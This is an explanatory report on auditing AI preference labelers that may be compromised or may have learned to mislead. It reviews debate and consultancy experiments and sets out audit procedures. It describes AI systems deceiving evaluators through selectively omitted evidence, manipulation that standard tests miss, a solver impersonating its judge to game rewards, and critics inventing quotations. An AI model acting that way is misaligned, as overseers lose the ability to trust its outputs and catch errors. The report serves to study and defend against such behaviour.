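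A labeler can see the topic of what it labels, though not who will audit it. If auditors are weak on medicine, a labeler trained on their verdicts could learn to be careless only on medical topics. Standard tests might not reveal this, since Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than before on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering the training data with an AI judge helped in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others. When the researchers let the trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad, the reasoning leaned heavily towards justifying whatever training had rewarded, even though they had not trained the reasoning itself. A labeler's rationales could likewise drift towards justifying whatever its training rewarded.

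These experiments used models of seven or eight billion parameters, and language models simulated the people who gave feedback during training. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic. Even so, the experiments and the theory together make a reasonably good case that approval training teaches models to mislead when the people giving approval cannot see the relevant facts. The case is much weaker when the approval comes from trained annotators who have the source material and the time to use it.

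### When a labeler would have this incentive

The dispute over training matters little for a deliberately corrupted labeler, because tampering has already supplied the wrong labels, and the human results from Wen and colleagues are a rough guide to how hurried reviewers handle persuasive errors, whatever their cause. It matters much more if nobody has corrupted the labeler, since training would then have to produce the misleading rationales.

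How a model came to mislead also affects how easily it can be detected. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version of the method had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the approval-trained model, the detector did little better than chance. A developer who tests a detector only on deliberately corrupted labelers could overestimate how well it finds labelers that learned to mislead by accident.

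Auditing gives a labeler an incentive to persuade auditors only if their acceptances feed back into its training. NVIDIA's labelers, for example, are rewarded for matching reference rankings and scores, so a rationale that pleases an auditor does not increase their reward. A developer could create this feedback directly by using acceptance as a reward. It could also arise less visibly if the developer trains the next labeler on labels that passed the audit, or tries several prompts and keeps the one with the fewest rejections.

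At realistic error rates, training on auditors' approval would mainly reward rationales that make sound labels easier to accept. Suppose 99% of labels are sound, and auditors accept 90% of those and 40% of the wrong ones. Raising acceptance of wrong labels to 65% would add only 0.25 percentage points to overall acceptance, while raising acceptance of sound labels to 95% would add almost five. If the same style of writing also makes wrong labels easier to accept, auditors will catch fewer errors, but the developer will see only a drop in rejections, which looks like an improvement.

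Training the labeler only on the rejections, as corrections, does not remove the problem, because it penalizes only the errors that auditors notice and so favours errors that are hard to notice. It is safer to take feedback from a random set of labels that somebody checks in full against the source, including labels that looked fine at first. The better results of the shopping assistants trained on outcomes support this, as does a control experiment in which Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness. Correctness rose, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards.

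A developer who cannot afford full checks may do better to keep audit verdicts out of the labeler's training. The loss would be small. In the earlier example of a 2,000-label audit with about 20 wrong labels, auditors who catch 60% of errors would find 12. Training on all the verdicts would gain those 12 corrections but would also reward the labeler for the eight errors they missed.

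## What debate experiments show about one-sided argument

An auditor who reads a labeler's rationale sees a case for one answer and no reply from the other side. Since 2023, several groups have put people in roughly that position in experiments called consultancies, where one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and a judge decides which answer is correct. Consultancy usually serves as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether debate could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but the consultancy results are more informative for someone running an audit.

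### How close a consultancy comes to an audit

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person who cannot verify an answer must rely on a single source that may be unreliable. Consultancy is the worst case because an adviser with the wrong answer deliberately defends it, whereas a model trained with RLHF may mislead only occasionally and by accident. An auditor reading a compromised labeler's rationale is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

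Laboratory judges have some advantages over an auditor. They can usually question the adviser over several rounds, while an auditor has only a fixed rationale to read. They also know that the adviser may be wrong, as it is half the time, whereas an auditor may seldom see a wrong label. Because the experimenters assign the answers, some advisers have to defend one that is clearly wrong. A compromised labeler's errors might all fall on close comparisons. But an auditor with enough time can usually open the source, which most of these judges cannot do.

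Consultancy experiments also don't separate the effect of the adviser's argument from the effect of its endorsement. The judge sees both together, and none of the experiments has a group that sees only the endorsement. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, the label alone accounted for most of the harm. Some of the apparent persuasion in consultancies may therefore be deference to the adviser.

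Published accuracy figures for consultancy average over right and wrong advisers, but an audit needs the two halves separately. The share of wrong advisers that judges overrule corresponds to the catch rate, c, and the share of right advisers that they overrule corresponds to the false rejection rate, f. With equal numbers of each,

consultancy accuracy = ½c + ½(1 − f)

An accuracy of 75% could mean that judges catch 60% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones, or that they catch 90% and reject 40%.

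### Early experiments with a hidden story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced debaters. The questions were about science fiction stories in QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Advisers could read the whole story. Judges saw only the advisers' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so the catch rate was 60%. If consultants argued for right and wrong answers equally often, the false rejection rate was about 12%. These rates happen to be close to the 60% and 10% used in the earlier sample-size examples.

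GPT-4 was worse at misleading people. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to notice, while an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts. With AI advisers, judges did no better in debate (78% correct) than in consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was a 2023 model with little tuning for the task, so the result doesn't show how well a current labeler could defend a wrong label.

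AI advisers did better the following year. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one human judges, again without seeing the stories, gave 953 verdicts on 47 QuALITY questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

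In the same experiment, each judge questioned the advisers in some sessions and read a finished transcript in others. Judges' accuracy was identical either way in debates and not significantly different in consultancies. An auditor's inability to question the labeler may therefore matter less than one would expect, although the finished consultancy transcripts included questions from another AI model.

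### Why judges reached wrong verdicts

Both groups of researchers reviewed the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes. A wrong verdict could have more than one cause, and the two groups' categories do not match exactly.

| Cause of wrong verdicts in consultancies | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the adviser | 52% | 74% |
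| Judge missed or misread something in the transcript | 20% | 11% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 24% | 3% |
| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 8% | No such category |
| Judge trusted the adviser without plausible evidence | No such category | 14% |

In the typical failure in Khan's consultancies, the adviser quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and left out the ones that refuted it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence and got none, so they couldn't tell an honest adviser who had none from a dishonest one who was withholding it.

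In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce the missing passage. Poor quotations chosen by the adviser with the right answer contributed to 67% of the remaining errors in Khan's debates. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in 46% of their debate errors.

These percentages need some caution because the researchers assigned the causes themselves, and Michael's figures for consultancy rest on about 25 wrong verdicts, so the 8% for rhetoric is two cases. More importantly, hiding the story from the judge is bound to produce many errors from missing evidence, so the figures apply better to an auditor who does not open the source than to one who does.

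### What happens as advisers become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also compared advisers who differed in persuasiveness, measured by how often AI judges sided with them. The judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did, because selecting persuasive arguments helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. The researchers' explanation is that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and have more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

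The evidence from human judges is thinner but consistent. In a smaller experiment with AI advisers weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, people's accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was right, and debate was less accurate. In Michael's study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human advisers raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%, though neither change was significant. Developers should therefore not assume that an audit based on labelers' rationales will catch as large a share of errors as the labelers get better at writing.

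Khan also tested how the advisers' own prose affected AI judges. The judges were most accurate when advisers could offer only verified quotations and least accurate when they could offer only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the side with the wrong answer. Good writing can apparently mislead judges somewhat, at least AI judges, even when the evidence stays the same.

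### Judges who start with an opinion

Most auditors know something about what they are checking, unlike judges who know nothing about a story and so begin with no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore used claims about COVID-19. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views of the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. A judge marked each claim true or false, spent three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, and then marked it again.

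Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies it barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. That flat average conceals large movements in both directions, which appear when the published results are regrouped by whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

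A one-sided case moved people by 22 to 24 points, whichever side it favoured. If the experiment were an audit, the catch rate would be 37% and the false rejection rate 16%. At those rates, detecting 1% corruption would require a sample of roughly 270,000 labels under the spot-check formula, compared with 32,400 in the earlier example. The starting accuracy shows that the claims were hard, so the experiment is closer to an audit of specialist material than of everyday requests.

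Most of the harm fell on judges with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. Sceptical judges showed no significant difference between the two formats.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found the same pattern with a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. The paper reports 507 human judgments across five experiments, and each participant took part in only one session. The topics were scientific developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in consultancies, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

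The next table gives the share of initially right judges who ended up wrong and the share of initially wrong judges who ended up right, both calculated from the two papers' figures.

| Judges | Session | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | Debate | 11% | 35% |
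| Carro and colleagues, all judges | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |

Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did, but far fewer judges abandoned a right answer in debate. In Rahman's consultancies, mainstream judges abandoned a right answer 52 times, and in 46 of those cases the consultant was wrong and contradicted the judge. An audit most needs people like these, who would have caught the error if they had kept to their own judgment.

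Carro's headline comparison is weaker than it looks. The debate group started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to rise. The final accuracies differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. After debate, 4 of 38 people abandoned a right answer, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. The authors wrote the competing statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

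### Confidence after hearing one side

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro's experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. In Rahman's experiment, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after gained 20.0 points of confidence in consultancies and 9.9 in debates.

Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which measure how well stated confidence matches the truth. Lower is better, and someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always answered "50%".

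Judges who were unsure at the start were the easiest to mislead. Among Rahman's judges with low initial confidence, 40.7% of those with a right answer abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 11.8% after a debate. Even among the most confident, 26.7% did so after a consultancy and 13.1% after a debate. Similarly, in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the least confident students were the most likely to switch to the AI's answer.

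After auditors read one-sided rationales, sending only the labels they feel unsure about to a second reviewer may miss the wrong labels that most need review, because the auditors may feel sure about them. This approach would make more sense after debates. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts that judges held with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%.

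### Pooling verdicts and using AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges would do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a vote. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for human judges in the study. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In a separate experiment, people gained nothing from discussing the question after reading the debate.

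The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had never voted together, and everyone in them had read both sides. Voting may not help auditors who have read only one side, because it amplifies whatever most of them already think. If three auditors judge independently and each catches a wrong label with probability c, the majority catches it with probability

c²(3 − 2c)

Taking the majority verdict of three independent auditors raises a catch rate of 60% to about 65% but lowers one of 37% to about 31%. Auditors who read the same rationale will tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces any gain. Khan and colleagues found that pooling human verdicts improved average accuracy even in consultancies, where a single AI argues for one answer. Pooling repeated verdicts from an AI judge improved accuracy in debates but lowered it very slightly in consultancies.

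AI judges gave less consistent results than people. In Carro's tests without induced beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so their accuracy had more room to fall than the human judges' did.

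The researchers also tested panels of AI judges. They gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them deliberate in threes. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models did not show this bias towards error. AI judges did better in Rahman and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o judges imitating the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. A developer who wants to replace human auditors with a model would have to test that model on the kind of label it would audit.

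### When an opponent does not help

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. In two 2022 studies that Carro and colleagues review, Parrish and colleagues gave people debates of one or two turns about QuALITY stories, and the debates did not make their answers more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate does not reliably beat a judge working alone when the debaters have no information hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage in the hidden-story experiments may therefore come more from giving the judge evidence than from having the debaters argue against each other.

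*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a judge that can already see all the information. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's performance in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, and made no difference in the other two.

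The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge working without a critic did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and seemed to be judging how believable the critic was instead. A human auditor who is shown a second opinion might also be tempted to judge that opinion without checking the work.

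When the critic did help, it was mostly because judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions. A one-sided defence made judges more likely to endorse both right and wrong solutions, much as Rahman's consultants did with people. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. The results also cover only labeling. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports encouraging results from a different use of debate, training a model against an opposing critic.

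### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic can also fail because the flaw is too hard to find. In an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning leads to a wrong conclusion, and neither side can find the error, even if both know there is one.

A common illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are no factors below a certain value and none above it. At least one of those statements must be false, but the honest debater might have to factor the number to show which, and that could take impractically long.

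The judge cannot reject every long argument that an opponent says has a flaw they can't locate, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much either. If one of fifty steps is wrong, a judge who checks five has a one in ten chance of finding it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments.

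Their reply is a debate with unequal roles:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of those probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

In the older form of debate, the opponent had to find the flaw. In the newer form, the estimator can express general doubt by giving many of the smaller claims low probabilities, and the prover has to show that a particular probability is wrong. A prover who doesn't know where its own argument fails cannot reliably show this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has.

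An honest prover can win too, but only with a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. For example, if a conclusion requires twenty independent steps to all be true, it is about 82% likely when each step is 99% likely, but only about 36% likely when each step is 95% likely. A conclusion that needs any three of five independent facts stays above 99% in both cases. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, to prevent incorrect ones from winning.

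This is a mathematical result, and the paper does not test it on people. The definition of stability in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed. It remains unclear how many real questions have stable arguments.

Obfuscation is probably a minor problem for most preference labels, because it is hard to hide a flaw in a rationale of a few sentences. It could matter more for labels on long proofs or large software changes. One option for those, based on the prover-estimator approach, is to put the burden of proof on the labeler, so that an auditor who cannot check a long rationale does not count it in the label's favour.

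### What carries over to label audits

Omitted evidence seems more dangerous to an auditor than eloquence alone. In both hidden-story experiments, wrong verdicts after consultancies resulted far more often from evidence the judge never saw than from rhetoric or misplaced trust. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the most heavily persuasive explanations likewise did not raise reliance any further than neutral ones. Persuasive writing still matters, since accuracy fell with better consultants, but it seems to mislead readers most when they lack the fact needed to rebut it.

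An auditor with access to the source should be harder to mislead than a consultancy judge, but how much harder depends on whether the auditor has time to use it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, hurried reviewers had the passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

Checking that quotations are genuine does not catch omissions. The consultants who deceived Khan's judges would have passed that check, and so would the labeler in the library example.

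Preference labels give the auditor the rejected answer, which a consultancy judge lacks. This answer can partly substitute for an opposing debater's argument, even though nobody wrote it as a rebuttal. In the library example, an auditor who compares the two summaries can find the disputed date without the rationale, and needs only the annual report to settle it.

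## Audit procedures that reduce the effect of a persuasive rationale

The surest way to make auditors compare the two answers themselves is to hide the label and rationale until they have done so. A developer can also restrict what a rationale may contain, let auditors question the labeler, or have a second model argue against the label. No published experiment appears to have tried any of these procedures on a compromised preference labeler, so the evidence comes from fact-checking, exam questions, business analysis and mathematics.

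### Judging before seeing the label

The auditor reads the request and both answers, in an order that gives no hint of the labeler's choice, and records which answer is better under the developer's criteria. The auditor records this verdict before seeing the label or the rationale, so neither can influence it. A mismatch between the verdict and the label counts as a rejection.

Researchers call a step like this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a problem before they can rely on advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which making an initial decision reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice. The protection is only partial if people can change their decision afterwards.

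Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two LSAT logical reasoning questions and two photographs of glass jars whose contents they had to count by eye. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the advice in its plain form switched to wrong advice 56% of the time when it contradicted their first answer. Rahman's judges also committed to an answer first, and consultants still talked many of them out of correct answers. An audit should therefore count the verdict the auditor gives before reading the rationale, even if the auditor later changes it.

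That experiment compared three ways of presenting the advice. Everyone in it answered before seeing the advice, so it cannot show how much answering first helped. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. Resisting wrong advice corresponds roughly to the catch rate, and resisting correct advice to the false rejection rate.

| Form of the advice | Resisted it when wrong | Resisted it when right | Gap |
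|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify it | 56% | 29% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
| Reasoning only, answer left unstated | 63% | 42% | 21 points |

The size of an audit depends on the square of that gap, so the last column matters more than the first. Highlighting mostly made people warier of both good and bad advice. Only the reminder improved both rates, and it takes no effort to add.

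It would be unwise to base an audit on that reminder, though. The evidence for it comes from two LSAT questions, with a p-value of 0.04, and the reminder did not clearly improve people's use of advice on the jars. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning over time. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the fact-checkers saw warnings in several places and still followed wrong judgments.

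Leaving the answer unstated had the largest drawbacks of any option. On the jar questions, people had to finish the calculation themselves, and the time they spent on the advice, relative to their time on the question, nearly doubled. Many seem to have ignored the advice instead, since the share who moved their answer towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%.

### What hiding the rationale costs

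Hiding rationales has a drawback, because honest ones stop auditors from rejecting sound labels. The audit formula from the discussion of spot-checks can quantify this drawback. As before, 1% of labels are corrupted, and the developer wants the extra rejections to be three times the noise. The catch rates and false rejection rates below are illustrative, not measured.

| What the auditors see before deciding | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Labels needed |
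|---|---|---|---|
| Neither label nor rationale | 60% | 10% | 32,400 |
| Honest rationales | 50% | 5% | 21,100 |
| A compromised labeler's rationales | 35% | 5% | 47,500 |

Auditors who see honest rationales miss more wrong labels, but they reject correct labels half as often. This reduces noise enough that the audit needs about a third fewer checks. Showing the rationales would therefore be the better choice if the developer could be sure the labeler was honest, but in that case there would be much less reason to run the audit.

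If a developer assumes the rationales are honest and checks 21,100 labels, but the labeler is compromised, the expected excess would be only twice the noise. The audit would then detect the problem about one time in six, compared with about half the time for 32,400 labels checked blind. With a 5% false rejection rate, showing rationales saves work only while the catch rate stays above about 41%, and the developer cannot measure that rate from an ordinary audit.

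The blind audit needs 11,300 more checks than the one with honest rationales. At Lambert's prices for human preferences, the extra checks would cost at least $11,300 and could easily cost ten times as much. A developer might reasonably pay this to guard against the possibility that the labeler is compromised.

The 10% false rejection rate is probably the least reliable of these inputs. Auditors who cannot see the label cannot limit their rejections to labels that are clearly wrong, so their rate could be closer to the 30% that raised the sample size to 210,000 in the earlier example. One remedy is to have auditors record how strongly they prefer their answer and to count only clear disagreements as rejections.

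Auditors can still use the rationales after giving their first verdicts. In a blind audit of 32,400 labels, they would reject about 3,400, of which only 194 would be corrupted. They could then read the rationales for those 3,400 and withdraw the rejections they now think mistaken. Persuasive rationales could also lead them to withdraw some of the 194 correct rejections, so the developer should keep the first verdicts for the alarm and have someone who has not read the rationales review a sample of the withdrawals.

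Judging before reading the rationale doesn't help an auditor who would have made the labeler's mistake unaided. An auditor who reads the two library summaries, finds B clearer and never notices the dates will choose B with or without a rationale. Judging first also doesn't help when a comparison is too hard for the auditors to judge.

### Limiting rationales to what auditors can check

A developer could hide the labeler's opinions and show the auditor only evidence: a passage from the source, a figure with its location, or the result of a test. The auditor would then know where to look without being given a conclusion.

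The best test of this idea with human raters comes from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who asked crowdworkers whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. An AI assistant had already broken each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotations, reasoned about them and reached a judgment. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It judged only 60.5% of them correctly, so they are closer to difficult comparisons than to easy ones.

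| Shown to the raters | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgments | 86% correct | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Overall judgment only | Significantly better than unaided | Slightly worse, not significant |

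Quotations with search results were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong. The assistant's full output helped most when the assistant was right and misled most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from Google DeepMind, had warned in 2025 that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

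In the last row, a wrong judgment alone did not significantly reduce accuracy, but a wrong judgment with reasons and evidence did (p < 0.001). This suggests that the reasons added to the harm but does not prove it, because the researchers compared each group with the unaided one and did not compare these two groups with each other.

According to the audit formula, unaided raters would need to check about 171,000 labels to detect 1% corruption, and raters given quotations would need to check about 79,000. Both numbers are impractical, as expected with difficult material, but the quotations cut the work by more than half. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false rejections. The rise in errors caught, from 61.5% to 64.0%, was not significant.

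The assistant in this experiment was also trying to find the truth. Jain and colleagues point out that its evidence may often have been sound even when its judgment was wrong, which would explain why the quotations did no harm. A compromised labeler would choose quotations to support its label, as the advisers who deceived Khan's judges did.

It would be better for a separate program or model, rather than the labeler, to choose the evidence. It could retrieve the relevant passages for both answers and for each criterion in the rubric, without knowing which answer the labeler preferred. In the library example, it would put the passage about the reading room next to the date in each summary, which would make the error plain. For code, the auditor should run tests that the labeler did not select. No experiment has compared evidence chosen by a labeler with evidence chosen independently, so the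 expected benefit is an inference from how the consultancies failed.

Practice also changed the results. By a later round, the same pool of raters had improved their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them, and output that included the assistant's judgments and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. A developer who adopts a form of help because it worked in a trial should repeat the trial once the auditors have some experience.

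### Accuracy rules and word limits

Developers could instead leave the rationale as prose and tell the labeler what it may include. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

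This is a large effect for one line of instruction, but it depends on the model following that line. A labeler that somebody has tampered with, or that has aims of its own, may not. The rule also doesn't prevent rationales that are true but incomplete, such as the one in the library example. It probably protects best against an honest labeler that embellishes. Auditors may find it more useful that later corrections reversed the false beliefs. A second reviewer who gives an auditor the facts therefore has a fair chance of correcting a false belief.

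A word limit is easier to enforce, since a program can count words. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters in experiments with 6,923 people. The advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. After practising with a coaching tool, the experts could tie with a model limited to human writing speed and message length.

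A length limit reduced persuasiveness in that study, but only to the level of coached experts, who are themselves persuasive. A short rationale also takes less time to read and gives the auditor fewer claims to check. But an honest labeler may need more space to explain a subtle error, and a compromised one can use the limit as an excuse to leave out the deciding criterion.

### Questioning the labeler

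An auditor who doubts a label could ask the labeler to explain it. A rationale can leave out a fact such as the opening date, but a direct question about the date would force the labeler either to give it or to evade.

When consultants at Boston Consulting Group kept challenging GPT-4's answer, the model defended it harder, according to Walsh in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) studied 72 consultants using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, many of which challenged the model or asked it to justify itself. In Walsh's account, the model first added statistics that supported its conclusion. Under further pressure, it apologised and flattered the consultant without changing its position, then used a widening mix of appeals to its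 credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user.

Walsh describes the model's tactics in more detail than their effect on the consultants' decisions, so the study is better evidence of escalation than of harm. GPT-4 is also an old model, and it was defending an honest attempt at the task. But the pattern is a concern for auditors who treat questioning as verification, because they end up reading a longer rationale tailored to their doubts.

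*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations about politics with a model changed people's views substantially more than a fixed 200-word message from the same kind of model. But Khan's judges were about as accurate whether they questioned the advisers or read a finished transcript. These results are compatible if questioning changes people's views without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

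Newer models may instead back down too easily. Most of the models in Wu's experiment readily changed their choices under pressure, and University of Arizona News' *Study* reported in September 2026 that, in tests of seven models, generative AI gave way to misinformed pressure and argument. Because a labeler may defend a wrong label or abandon a correct one, auditors can learn little about the label from how the labeler reacts to a challenge.

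Questioning the labeler can still help if the auditor will look up the answer. For example, the auditor can check the answer to "Which page gives the opening date?" in the report, while "Are you sure that B is better?" invites more argument. Walsh reports the researchers' advice to do such checks outside the chat. However, the labeler can still withhold evidence, as Khan's consultants did.

Questioning the labeler takes time, which limits how widely auditors could use the method. The political conversations averaged nine minutes. At that rate, questioning the labeler about 32,400 labels would take 4,860 hours, but questioning it about the 160 disputed labels in the earlier adjudication example would take 24 hours. The method therefore suits the second review, where the reviewer should already have the source open.

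### Adding an independent critic

A critic is a second model that looks for reasons why a label is wrong. Unlike hiding labels or verifying quotations, it can supply information the labeler left out. The strongest recent evidence on critics comes from training, where the judge is another AI model rather than a person.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct, and the solver earned reward for convincing it. In the debate version, a critic wrote a short objection before the judge decided, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The same model played solver and critic and learned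 from both roles.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

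| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues admit that their statistics overstate how certain it is, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. A developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

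One of their negative results concerns preference labels. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This was a preliminary run, but it is a reason not to assume that a wrong answer will be obvious next to a right one.

### Critics that mislead the judge

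A critic also has an incentive to persuade. In early runs without word limits, the critic's objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them, but they acknowledge that the limits sometimes kept a critic from explaining a real error properly.

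Instructing critics to be honest made no lasting difference to their behavior. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, while others were told to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, both kinds quibbled over the wording of problems and rarely conceded, because the reward had overridden their instructions. An auditor should therefore check what a critic was rewarded for in training before trusting its objections or its failure to object.

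The judge became less accurate when the researchers stopped it from reasoning at length. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. A hurried auditor may resemble this weakened judge more than the standard one, though a program that checks quotations would at least catch the invented ones.

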